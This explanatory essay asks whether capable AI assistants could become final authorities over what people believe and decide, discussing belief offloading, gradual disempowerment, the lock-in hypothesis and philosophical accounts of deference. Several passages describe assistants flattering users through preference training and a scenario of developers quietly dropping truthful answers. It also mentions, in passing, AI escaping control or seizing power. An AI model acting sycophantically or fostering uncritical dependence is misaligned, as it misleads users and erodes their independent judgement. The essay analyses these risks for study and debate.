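# Whether Capable and Trusted AI Systems Can Be Kept from Becoming Final Authorities over Belief and Choice

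## What it would mean for an AI system to be a final authority

A final authority is a source whose verdict in practice ends an inquiry or settles a decision, because nobody checks, appeals or can overrule it. A source can hold this position by law, as a supreme court does, or by circumstance, as the only doctor on a remote island may.

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could come to hold the same position. They are built on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text, and they answer questions on almost any subject in ordinary language. If most people came to treat the answers of a few such systems as final, those systems and the companies behind them would have great influence over what humanity believes and chooses.

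### Authority, deference and persuasion

An epistemic authority is a source that a person has reason to believe because it is more likely than she is to be right on the matter. A radiologist reading a scan is one, and so is a railway timetable. A practical authority is a source whose directive people treat as settling what to do, like a referee whose call stands even when a replay contradicts it. A source often has one kind of authority without the other. A weather forecaster, for example, knows more than most people about tomorrow's rain but has no say in whether they go out. Neither kind of authority has to be final, since a second radiologist can reread the scan and a league can overturn a result.

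A person defers when she adopts a source's verdict because the source gave it, and is persuaded when she adopts it because of the reasons that came with it. As a rough test, she was persuaded if she would drop the belief on learning that the argument was bad, and she deferred if she would keep it for as long as the source stood by it. Someone who has an assistant translate a leaflet or find a clinic's phone number is ordinarily using a tool, neither deferring nor being persuaded.

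People who use AI assistants may find it hard to tell whether they are judging an assistant's reasons or deferring to it, because assistants nearly always give fluent reasons, whether or not the reader can evaluate them. A person may feel persuaded by an explanation even though she could not have told if it were wrong.

Deference can still be reasonable. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, starts from an old point in philosophy that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on scientists, journalists and other people for most of what they know. The worry about final authority is limited to cases where the source is wrong and nobody is in a position to notice.

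### One patient, four steps

A patient with torn cartilage in her knee has to choose between surgery and physiotherapy. At first, she asks an AI assistant, her sister, her family doctor and a friend who had the operation, and she treats the assistant's answer as one opinion among several. If it contradicts the doctor's, she notices and asks why.

After a few good answers, she starts asking the assistant first. It replies at once and she doesn't need an appointment. She still sees the doctor, but she arrives with the assistant's account of the options, and her questions are based on it. Many people seem to be in a similar position. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found in March that about as many American adults turn to AI for health information as to social media, many of them because of cost and access to care. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information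 Jumps* reports the largest increases among people aged 45 and over and first-time users, and slightly higher trust among those without regular access to care. People in that last group have no regular doctor who might contradict the assistant.

Suppose a patient asks only an AI assistant about her knee. It recommends surgery, and she stops looking for advice. The assistant is now a final authority over her beliefs about her knee, because she consulted nobody else who could have corrected it. It does not yet decide her treatment, because a surgeon can look at the scan and refuse to operate, and an insurer can decline to pay.

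Finally, the clinic and the insurer come to rely on the same assistant. The clinic is short of staff and the assistant's recommendations have mostly been good, so it books whatever the assistant recommends. The insurer pays only for what the assistant supports. If the patient appeals, a reviewer puts the case to the assistant again and copies out the reply. The assistant is now a final authority over the treatment itself. The patient could have escaped her earlier dependence by asking somebody else, but now doubting the assistant's answer doesn't change what the clinic books or the insurer pays for.

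Nobody granted the assistant any power. A doctor still signs the form, and the insurer's rules may still provide for human review. People keep the formal right to overrule the assistant but have stopped using it, each for an ordinary reason such as saving an hour or avoiding blame for departing from a recommendation that is usually right. The model need not have changed, and could have given the same answer on the first day. Finality depends on the people and institutions around a system, so it can also disappear quickly, even through one surgeon who reads the scan herself and can cancel the operation.

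### What is different about an assistant

People have long relied on encyclopedias, search engines and experts, and most of these did not become final authorities in this sense. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI assistants differ mainly in the form of their answers. A search engine returns a ranked list of competing pages with visible origins, which the user has to compare. An assistant searches, selects, weighs and summarises in one go, and the user sees a single reply. They argue that this weakens source monitoring, the psychological term for keeping track of where a claim came from and how far to trust its origin. Because the user always has an explanation available, she feels that she understands, but she loses the means to check it.

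That contrast is partly a matter of degree, because many searchers never got past the top result and assistants can attach links. Gutoreva and her co-authors also concede that nobody has directly validated their framework. Still, a reader with a list of links can look further down the page for a second opinion, while a reader with one composed answer has to think of asking for another.

The range of questions a source can answer also matters. An encyclopedia covers nearly every subject but has nothing on a particular patient's knee, and her surgeon knows about the knee but can't help with her lease. An AI assistant will answer questions about both in one conversation, so someone with good reason to trust it on one subject may also trust it on another where they have no such reason.

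Developers can also give an assistant memory, so that what a user has told it shapes later replies. Marchal and colleagues expect future agents to recall a person's history and preferences over years, perhaps anticipating needs before the person states them. A good family doctor does something similar, but for a few thousand patients and only during office hours. Assistants are available at any hour, and people use them when doctors' offices are closed. *State of the Prompt*, a Rutgers University study of 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations shared by an opt-in panel of Americans, found that health questions peak at around five and six in the morning, when they make up about one conversation in eight.

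The last difference is that one model serves millions of people at once. A surgeon with a mistaken view of cartilage tears misleads her own patients, and another surgeon may not share the mistake, but a model with the same view can repeat it to everyone who asks.

### Belief offloading

In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) call what happens to the patient's beliefs over the four steps "belief offloading." Psychologists already use the term "cognitive offloading" for habits such as storing phone numbers in a phone instead of remembering them. In belief offloading, a person relies on an AI to form, keep or revise a belief that guides what she does. In the simplest case, she believes something mainly because an AI endorsed it.

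The paper's definition has three conditions. A person comes to believe a proposition, such as "I need the operation", because of the system's output, whether the system recommended that conclusion or only framed the choice so that some considerations stood out. She then reasons from the belief or acts on it. Her later thinking and conduct stay consistent with it after the conversation ends. The paper introduces all three conditions as necessary but later allows that the first two may be enough, and it describes offloading as a matter of degree.

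In their deliberately small example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks an assistant which grocery store to go to, and it suggests Waitrose, an expensive chain. She keeps shopping there and gradually comes to see herself as a Waitrose sort of person, though by her own values she would have chosen the cheaper Aldi. If she had instead asked about prices and quality and used the answer to choose Aldi, she would have left only the search to the assistant.

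The paper's most useful distinction for judging authority is between delegation and offloading. In delegation, a person has the system do the research but draws the conclusion herself, which the paper summarizes as "research this; I'll decide". In offloading, endorsement of the conclusion also passes to the system. The paper further distinguishes assisted offloading, in which the user questions the system and works through its reasons, from automated offloading, in which she takes a settled conclusion at face value. Automated offloading is very close to deference as defined above, while assisted offloading overlaps with persuasion. Offloading can be intentional, as when someone asks for a verdict, or unintentional, as when a default or a ranking steers her without her noticing.

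The remaining distinctions concern how far the effects of offloading reach. A belief counts as basic if it came directly from the AI, and non-basic if it rests on something offloaded earlier. If a person relies on an assistant to judge which news outlets are reliable, and then believes those outlets, she acquires many non-basic beliefs from one answer. Offloading is local when it affects a single belief or decision, and network-level when it also changes the beliefs connected to it.

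One could object that all this also describes learning from a teacher or a doctor. Guingrich and her colleagues reply that a human witness passes on a belief held elsewhere, while an AI generates or frames the claim in a way the user would not have reached alone. This reply seems weak, because a surgeon explaining a scan also frames claims in a way the patient would not have reached alone. Breadth, memory and the number of people consulting the same model distinguish AI more clearly. The paper is also conceptual. It contains no measurements and leaves open how anyone would detect when a passing suggestion becomes a lasting belief.

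### How developers train assistants, and why they can flatter

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which gives it a broad store of information but no particular way of answering questions. They then fine-tune it. In one common method, human raters compare pairs of answers to the same question, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, fitted so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. They also write specifications, which describe how the assistant should behave, and use them to guide raters or to have another model grade the answers.

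The score's weakness is that it tracks what raters prefer, and people tend to like agreement. A rater who holds a false belief, or who cannot check a technical claim, may rate a pleasant confirmation above an accurate correction, and training then reinforces the behavior that was rated higher. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to put agreeing with or flattering the user ahead of accuracy. Ratings can keep reinforcing sycophancy even when a specification forbids it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained of flattery, and it partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

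A sycophantic assistant is an odd kind of authority because its opinions can come from the user. If the patient reveals that she hopes for surgery, the assistant may present her preference as its own independent opinion, and she will believe more firmly that surgery is right for her.

### How many people ask, and what they ask for

OpenAI had more than a billion active users by the end of July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By early December, the company said ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February, and more than 100 million of them were paying, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes OpenAI's Adam Fry as saying that ChatGPT now handles about a fifth as many search-like queries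 as Google.

Much of this is advice-seeking, though the share depends on how the categories are defined. OpenAI publishes monthly figures from an automated classification of a million messages that adults sent from consumer accounts. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical guidance was the largest category in September 2026, at 28.1%. That category includes tutoring and requests for ideas, so the figure overstates advice in the everyday sense. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a narrower figure, from an internal OpenAI document that an employee gave to the *New York Times*. Users ask for life advice in about 15% of conversations, and nearly half of those conversations are about relationships and other interpersonal problems.

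The pattern is similar at work. Rijo's *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (2026) reports that decisions account for 21.6% of American work requests, the largest share of any activity, and that requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year. The data exclude company accounts, so they probably miss much business use, as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges.

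Health is the largest subject in the Rutgers University panel. It is the main topic of 10.2% of conversations, and 22% touch on it if emotional support is included. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports on a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults. The survey found that people use chatbots to try to diagnose themselves and to understand lab results, and that nearly all of those who use them for health call the information helpful.

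Counts of questions are weak evidence of how people treat the answers, because someone can ask for advice and ignore it. The Rutgers researchers got a little closer by looking at what users typed next in conversations about politics. Users asked for evidence in 0.22% of those conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. Both rates are low, but chat logs don't record a person opening another tab or phoning a friend, so the figures are only a minimum for how often people checked the answers.

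### Three views of where this leads

Some writers think AI systems will become final authorities by default, because each small handover saves somebody effort and those who hold out fall behind. The best-known version of this argument is called gradual disempowerment. Others think it is right to defer to a better judge, and a few philosophers go as far as preemption, the position that an authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons instead of being weighed with them. A third group expects people and institutions to keep the last word, since courts, professions and rival sources have survived earlier technologies and have their own reasons for guarding their powers.

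The disagreement is partly about values, especially whether it matters who makes a decision if the decision is a good one. Much of it is factual. People disagree about whether users stop judging for themselves once an AI has answered, and whether repeated use and personalisation make this worse. They also disagree about whether trust is moving from institutions to AI systems, which some surveys are now trying to measure, and whether dependence on a few models pushes many people towards the same beliefs and mistakes. The practical question is whether designers and lawmakers can maintain a human check that people still use.

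## The view that people and institutions will hand over judgement by default

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes people slowly losing their influence over the economy, culture and government because AI does one job after another better or more cheaply than they do. In this account, AI systems do more or less what their operators ask, and nobody plots to bring about the loss. Most other warnings about catastrophic AI concern a sudden event, such as a system that escapes its operators or a person who uses one to build a weapon.

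### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and his co-authors start with two reasons why institutions serve people as well as they do, though they don't claim that institutions do this perfectly or even justly. The first is that people steer institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or taking their money elsewhere. The second is that institutions depend on people to do the work, pay the taxes, fill the army and obey the rules, so their leaders can neglect the public only so far. They consider the second reason more important, and easy to overlook because no society has ever been without this dependence. AI that could do most human work would remove this dependence.

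American consumers account for around 70% of national spending, and wages have made up around 60% of national income for over a century. A worker can buy things because other people pay for her work. If AI does that work instead, she loses both her spending power and the ability to threaten a strike. Managers who keep strict human oversight over AI decisions will be slower than rivals who don't, and may go out of business. The handover can also begin before the technology is ready. Once firms and students expect AI to take over a skill, they stop investing in it, which the paper calls "anticipatory disinvestment." For example, a hospital that expects software to read its scans has less reason to train radiologists, and later has fewer people who can tell when the software is wrong.

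Culture has had a similar safeguard, because ideas and customs needed people to carry them, and a custom that ruined its community tended to die out with it. That limit weakens if AI systems write, spread and increasingly consume culture. The paper's early example is Sydney, a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users' posted conversations with Sydney and journalists' articles about it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it so easily.

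In discussing the state, Kulveit and colleagues draw on research into "rentier states," whose governments get more of their revenue from oil or other rents than from taxing their citizens, and so have less need to listen to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might be in the same position. It would also need fewer soldiers who could refuse an order and fewer officials who could use their discretion. The paper comes closest to describing final authority, in the sense used here, when it discusses legislators who keep the formal decision but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law is.

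Kulveit and colleagues argue that these three areas cannot be relied on to keep each other in check, because influence between them can run in either direction. The tobacco industry, for example, spent its profits on changing both policy and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one area can also increase dependence on another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages, but citizens then depend on a government that no longer depends on them. If it polices AI-made content to protect culture, officials gain power over what voters read.

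The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but decide very little, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to secure food or land. Final authority over belief and choice requires only relative disempowerment. The paper lists possible remedies, including mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but predicts that limits on AI influence will serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and a country that holds back may lose ground to one that doesn't. According to the paper, nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

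This whole argument rests on incentives and historical analogies, with no measurement of how far the process has gone. The oil analogy also has exceptions. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions built while a government needs its citizens can last after that need declines.

### How one person stops checking

Individual habits can lead to the same outcome without any change in who earns or governs. The process starts with sensible choices, like those the knee patient made, and no single decision along the way looks like a mistake. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls the result "authority displacement", meaning that AI gradually replaces human experts because it is always available and appears to know the subject.

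People who hand over judgement then get less practice at it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) presents the effects named in its title as evidence for gradual disempowerment in individual minds. It attributes them to developers optimising assistants for immediate helpfulness, which can weaken users' later abilities. Marchal and colleagues add that an agent which solves problems before its user has put them into words might also weaken her curiosity, since she never has to notice what she doesn't know.

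Some of the evidence for this step is weak. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Gerlich in which frequent users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking, with cognitive offloading statistically linking the two. But this is a correlation, and people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. History gives this step little support either. As Gutoreva and colleagues point out, people who handed memory and calculation to earlier tools often reorganised their mental work and specialised instead of declining. They think generative AI may be different because it also weighs the evidence and recommends what to do. Someone who gives up evaluating arguments loses the skill she would need to notice a bad one, unlike a bookkeeper who gave up mental arithmetic but could still see that a total looked wrong.

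Checking also becomes harder relative to asking. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, working draft, March 2026) uses the term "epistemic flood" for a situation in which plausible text is far easier to produce than to verify. Fact-checkers and peer reviewers can read only a limited amount. The problem would remain even if most of the text were true. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which considers a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, warns that decision-makers may find it harder to choose between conflicting pieces of AI advice even when much of the advice is accurate.

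Finally, those who still check lose out to those who don't. Suppose two law firms use the same assistant, which is right 99 times in 100. One firm has a lawyer verify every citation and charges for her time, and the other sends the draft straight out. For months, the only difference clients see is that the first firm charges more. Whether checking disappears seems to depend heavily on the trade. Competition pushes it out where mistakes show up years later or the harm falls on somebody else, but the careful firm keeps its customers where mistakes quickly cause serious harm, as in aviation.

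### Persuasion, offloading and feedback loops

Thirty researchers, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, reviewed the evidence for this kind of decline in 2026. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) names three main mechanisms that could damage humanity's collective ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well.

One is persuasion and manipulation. People can deliberately use AI to manipulate others politically or economically, or to radicalise them, and developers can cause harm unintentionally, as with sycophancy. Another is cognitive offloading, which the review considers a risk to people's own thinking and different in kind with AI than with earlier technologies. The last is feedback loops, in which people and AI systems learn from each other's output, and AI systems from one another's, narrowing the range of ideas available to both. Yang and colleagues say these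 loops already make ideas more alike and may later split people into separate groups.

They think the three mechanisms probably amplify one another. Once the knee patient has stopped comparing sources, for example, she has little basis for questioning a persuasive answer. She has the operation and recommends it on a patients' forum in words she took from the assistant. A developer trains the next model on the forum. Another patient, more careful than she was, seeks a second opinion by checking the assistant's advice against the forum. The two agree, but the forum's advice also came from the assistant.

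Yang and colleagues don't think decline is inevitable. They say AI could do more than any earlier tool to improve how people reason, but that this won't happen by default.

Other writers have focused on the feedback loop between people and AI. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, model people and language models as a single system of use, generation and retraining, because researchers usually study people's offloading of thinking to AI separately from the decay of models trained on their own output. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) compares the loop to the printing press, which shaped what people thought and therefore what was worth printing next. It describes the new loop as faster, larger and harder to see into, and calls the long-run consequences "genuinely unknown."

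### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), gives the most detailed account of such a loop. They use "lock-in" to mean a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives shrink or vanish. They predict that feedback between people and language models will eventually lead a population into false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

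In the model, one assistant and *N* users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each round, every user takes a new measurement that is noisy but right on average. She combines all her measurements so far with the assistant's latest estimate to form an overall view. The assistant then learns every user's overall view, combines them and broadcasts the result. Everyone reasons correctly, except that each user treats the assistant as an independent source. Its estimate already contains her own earlier view, so she counts her own evidence twice. The assistant then learns her inflated view and includes it in the next estimate, and she counts the same evidence again.

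The outcome depends on two measures of trust: λ₁, the weight the assistant's training gives to each user's stated confidence, and λ₂, the weight each user gives to the assistant's. A weight of 1 means taking the stated confidence at face value, and a weight of 0.1 means discounting it tenfold. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs settle on the truth if (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and almost surely never do if it is greater than 1.

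That product is the factor by which confidence grows on each trip from the assistant to the users and back. With 100 users and weights of 0.2 on both sides, it is 4. After ten trips, confidence from the first exchange has grown about a millionfold, while each user has collected only twenty new measurements. In this model, the early estimate, including any chance error, therefore outweighs anything a user can still observe, even though new evidence keeps arriving.

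With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold, which Qiu and colleagues call a relatively weak condition. They add that it won't automatically hold for very large groups, because people give each respondent in a poll of millions less weight than each friend in a conversation with five. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything an assistant learns without relying on people's opinions, and Qiu and colleagues leave open how far these would counteract the loop.

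They then ran a text-based simulation with 100 agents, each played by the small language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Each round they consulted an "authority" played by the same model. They took it for an expert, but it only summarised the group's own opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. In one run, on the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the agents began evenly divided and after 200 rounds clustered around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents were language models instructed how much to trust the authority, and they received no outside information, so the result is weak evidence of how people would behave.

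Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, concentrated on the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion, and measured how diverse they were. If models learn from users and pass what they learn back to them, diversity should fall over time. It should also start falling faster whenever a new version, trained on newer human data, replaces an old one.

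Diversity fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. Results were clearer for the version changes, where the trend in the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts bent downwards at all three dates with usable data. The result for one of those dates was less consistent on other measures of diversity. Six variants of an analysis that followed the most active 1% of users individually all pointed towards lower diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

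Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occur. Messages can also narrow without beliefs becoming locked in. For example, a person may type about fewer subjects because she has found out what the assistant is good for. The data match something the hypothesis predicts, but they involve models that are now several generations old, and they don't show anyone becoming unable to change her mind.

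### A worked example

A simpler calculation separates two questions that the lock-in model combines: who influences whose opinions, and whether the truth affects those opinions. It follows the statistician Morris DeGroot's approach, in which people repeatedly average their opinions with those of others. The numbers below are illustrative and aren't estimates for real assistants.

Suppose people believe on average that 20% of patients with a certain injury need surgery, and an assistant's answers imply 70%. Each round, people move a share *w* of the way towards the assistant, and retraining moves the assistant a share *u* of the way towards people. If *x* is the people's view and *y* the assistant's, then

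new *x* = *x* + *w*(*y* − *x*)

new *y* = *y* + *u*(*x* − *y*)

The quantity *ux* + *wy* stays the same from round to round, because whatever the first term gains the second loses. The two views converge to (*ux*₀ + *wy*₀)/(*u* + *w*), where *x*₀ and *y*₀ are the starting views. The assistant's starting view has a weight of *w*/(*u* + *w*) in that final view. If people move 10% of the way each round and the assistant 1%, that weight is 0.10/0.11, or 91%. Everyone ends up believing that about 65% of patients need surgery, and half the gap between the two views closes within six rounds.

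The assistant dominates here only because people adjust faster than it does. It may also have been right, in which case people have simply learned something true.

Suppose people also learn from the world, moving a share *e* of the way towards the true figure each round. However small *e* is, both sides eventually reach the truth, and the long-run weight of the assistant's starting view drops from 91% to zero. But this can take a very long time. With *e* at 1%, people without an assistant would halve their error every 69 rounds. With the assistant, once the two views have met, halving the error takes about 830 rounds, because people keep moving back towards an assistant that learns the truth only through them. If retraining also moves the assistant 1% of the way towards the truth directly each round, the halving time returns to 69 rounds.

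Whether an assistant traps people in an error thus depends a good deal on whether its developers train it on the world or on its users' opinions. It also depends on *e* staying above zero. In the lock-in model, *e* effectively falls to zero because growing confidence leaves less and less weight for new evidence. It would also fall if people stopped looking things up or lost the skill to judge what they find.

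### Could people change their minds and turn back?

Nobody has to consult an assistant, and a gradual problem leaves time to respond. The second point is one of the main ones in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online that contains some of the best criticism of Kulveit's paper. If AI systems or a small group seized power suddenly, it might be too late to act by the time the danger was plain. A slow loss of influence would give people years to see what was going wrong, with better evidence than anyone has today and AI to help them. If everyone were losing control, they would also all have an enormous incentive to stop it.

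OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update fits this picture, but users could tell that the model was flattering them, and the company only had to restore an earlier version. A clinic that let its radiologists go five years ago can't return to reading its own scans next week. A firm that gives up the assistant while its competitors keep it puts only itself at a disadvantage. So a choice that each person makes voluntarily can still be very hard for all of them to undo. In *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas*, He, Qiu and colleagues (2025) worry about hidden influence in how developers build AI, but they think early interventions may reverse the damage. That view is more hopeful, and it is also a reason not to wait.

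In the comments below the critic's notes, Kulveit offers the British monarchy as an example of formal power that has lost most of its meaning. The British tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Centuries ago the king had a real say in what it collected and could spend the money, but now he can do neither. Another commenter objects that this change hardly happened quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The objection seems right about the history, and it also suggests that people who still have formal power tend to notice when someone is taking it away, and to fight back.

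### Would a truthful assistant warn them?

The critic's other main argument is about alignment, which roughly means that AI systems do what people want. If developers build truthful assistants far more capable than any person, the leaders of governments and AI companies can ask them where things are heading, and will learn that they are about to lose control. There are only a few dozen such leaders, they deal with each other repeatedly, and AI can help them reach agreements. The critic guesses that all of humanity losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people.

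Even under that last possibility, most people would lose the final say, because they would defer to systems that a few owners control.

In an everyday version of the same idea, an honest assistant could tell the knee patient that her case is uncertain and that she should see a surgeon. *AI for epistemics* lists many ways AI tools could directly improve people's thinking, and notes that automation could also give them more time to think. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects the overall effect on reasoning to be positive. *Beware epistemic collapse*, a reply to that paper, allows that this may be right but argues that the paper badly underestimates how destabilising the period would be and how much work a good outcome would take.

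David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, has defended the pessimistic side in several interviews. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on global risks, interviewed him about the claim that solving alignment would not be enough. According to Robert Wiblin's summary, he puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%. This estimate is his own informed judgement and isn't based on a model or data set. Duvenaud has also written that people will at least sometimes notice that their assistants are biased, but that noticing won't matter much. He says Wikipedia is visibly slanted on some political topics but is still the best source for most people who don't know an expert, so a warning about bias helps only if they have a better alternative.

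People may also not want the warnings. In the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*, Duvenaud discusses why alignment might become unpopular. The critic, trying to build the best case for the other side, describes how customers could come to prefer assistants that flatter them and their political faction, while developers quietly stop offering truthful answers on subjects that make the company look bad. In this scenario, a minority still uses honest systems, but everyone else takes its warnings as attacks. The critic found this "more convincing than I expected," though still not very likely. Developers have to make AI truthful on questions where people can check the answers, and that truthfulness may carry over to other questions. Developers' employees will also want honest answers.

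Kulveit replies by asking whom the systems would be aligned to. A tax authority's AI would presumably serve the tax authority. He thinks the nominal head of a large institution is often closer to its servant than its master, so faithful AI could make the institution stronger without giving any human more say. If the AI obeyed a president personally instead, the country would be on its way to a dictatorship. The critic answers that officials would foresee this and change the system's goals, which assumes that they can agree on new goals and still have the power to set them.

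Better-behaved models also would not remove every pressure on institutions, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues show with the example of public consultations. Officials have long taken a detailed, well-written letter as a sign that the writer knew about the issue and cared enough to spend an evening on it. With an AI assistant, anyone can now send one in a minute. Officials can then no longer tell which writers care about the issue, even if every letter is honest and comes from a real citizen whose assistant did exactly what they asked.

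## The view that deferring to a better judge is right

Some philosophers see nothing wrong with letting a better judge settle what a person believes or does. If an AI assistant is more likely than a knee patient to be right about whether surgery will help her, she will on average be worse off following her own opinion. On this view, an AI system can earn authority much as a good doctor does, and stopping people from deferring to it leaves them with more false beliefs and worse treatment.

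### Raz's test for authority

The best-known version of this argument comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who was writing about governments and laws. His "normal justification thesis," proposed in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), holds that one person normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by treating the first person's directives as binding than by deciding for herself. As Owens puts it more simply in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, you are more likely to do what you ought to have done anyway if you let someone else decide. Raz called his account the service conception because authority is supposed to serve the people under it.

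Suppose a hiker follows a mountain guide through fog. The hiker has a reason to stay away from the cliff whether or not the guide is there, but only the guide knows where the edge is. If she weighed each instruction against her own guess, she would sometimes follow the guess, and she would usually be wrong when she did. So she should let the instruction replace her guess. Raz calls such an instruction a preemptive reason. It gives her a reason to act and a reason not to act on competing considerations.

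Preemption can be limited in scope. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a manager's order replaces an employee's view about which task would be more efficient, but the manager's authority might not extend to tasks that are dangerous or immoral.

Raz added two conditions that matter for AI. The first is that authority covers only matters on which getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker might choose better husbands than most women do, but many women would still want to choose their own. The second is that people must be able to know that the authority is legitimate. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* explains this as being able to form reliable beliefs about its legitimacy, and criticises Raz's account because of this condition. If the condition stands, an assistant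 that happened to give excellent advice would still lack authority over people who could not find out how good its advice was.

### Zagzebski's argument about belief

Linda Zagzebski, a philosopher of knowledge and religion, applied Raz's account to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. Baril's review, which has the same title, sets out the argument. Everyone has to trust her own mind to some extent, because she can't test her memory or eyesight without relying on them. Other people have similar faculties, so to be consistent, she has to trust them to some extent too. Some of them are better placed than she is to find the truth on a particular subject, and she should treat those people as authorities. For Zagzebski, an authority's belief is a reason that "replaces my other reasons" rather than simply adding to them.

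Each person judges for herself who qualifies as an authority. She should defer if she conscientiously concludes that beliefs taken from the authority will survive her own later reflection better than beliefs she works out alone. Zagzebski counts even thermometers and satellite navigation as authorities in this sense. When somebody tells us something, however, we have to trust the speaker's sincerity as well as her accuracy, which is harder to do with an assistant that has learned to flatter.

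Preemption doesn't require blind obedience. If a doctor whose advice has always been sensible tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority. Baril notes that Zagzebski sometimes seems to accept a more moderate position than her official one. Baril also doubts the step from trusting oneself to trusting others. Zagzebski defends self-trust partly because it avoids inner conflict. Baril compares this to trusting yourself because someone will give you a cupcake if you do, which gives you no reason to trust another person, however similar their mind is to yours.

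### Two judges and a yes-or-no question

Deference also has a simpler defence, which doesn't depend on Zagzebski's account of self-trust. If an authority is right more often than you are, mixing in your own view risks lowering your accuracy. Lange (2025) calls this the "track-record" argument in *Epistemic Deference to AI*.

Suppose an AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a person on 70%. Their errors are independent, and "yes" is the right answer as often as "no." Out of 100 questions, the results on average are:

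| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 63 | 27 |
| **AI wrong** | 7 | 3 |

The AI is right on 27 of the 34 questions on which they disagree, or 79%. The person therefore does best by giving the AI's answer every time, even when she feels sure of her own. If she always followed her own judgement, she would get 20 more questions wrong out of every 100. If each question were a choice of treatment, 20 more patients would receive the wrong treatment.

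Her opinion is still useful, because it should change how confident she is in the AI's answer. She and the AI agree on 66 questions and are right on 63 of them, or 95%. If she ignored her own view, she would be 90% confident every time, which is too low when they agree and too high when they disagree. Seven of the AI's ten mistakes are among the 34 questions on which they disagree, so if she took only those 34 to a specialist who was always right, her accuracy would rise from 90% to 97%.

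Several weaker judges can also outvote a stronger one. If three people who are each right 70% of the time independently reach the same answer and the AI disagrees, the three are right about 59% of the time. But their agreement is much weaker evidence if all three got their answer from the same assistant.

The result also changes if the person knows where the AI is weak. Suppose the AI is still right 90% of the time overall, but on a tenth of the questions it is right only 60% of the time and she is right 95% of the time. If she can recognise those questions, overriding the AI on them and deferring on the rest raises accuracy to 93.5%.

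She has to be fairly good at recognising these questions, though not perfect. If her overall accuracy is still 70%, each one she correctly picks out adds 35 percentage points to her chance of being right. Each time she mistakenly overrides the AI on an ordinary question, her chance falls by about 26 points, assuming the question is typical of the rest. Overriding therefore helps only if at least 43% of the questions she picks belong to the special tenth. Someone who overrides the AI whenever she feels strongly may easily fall below that.

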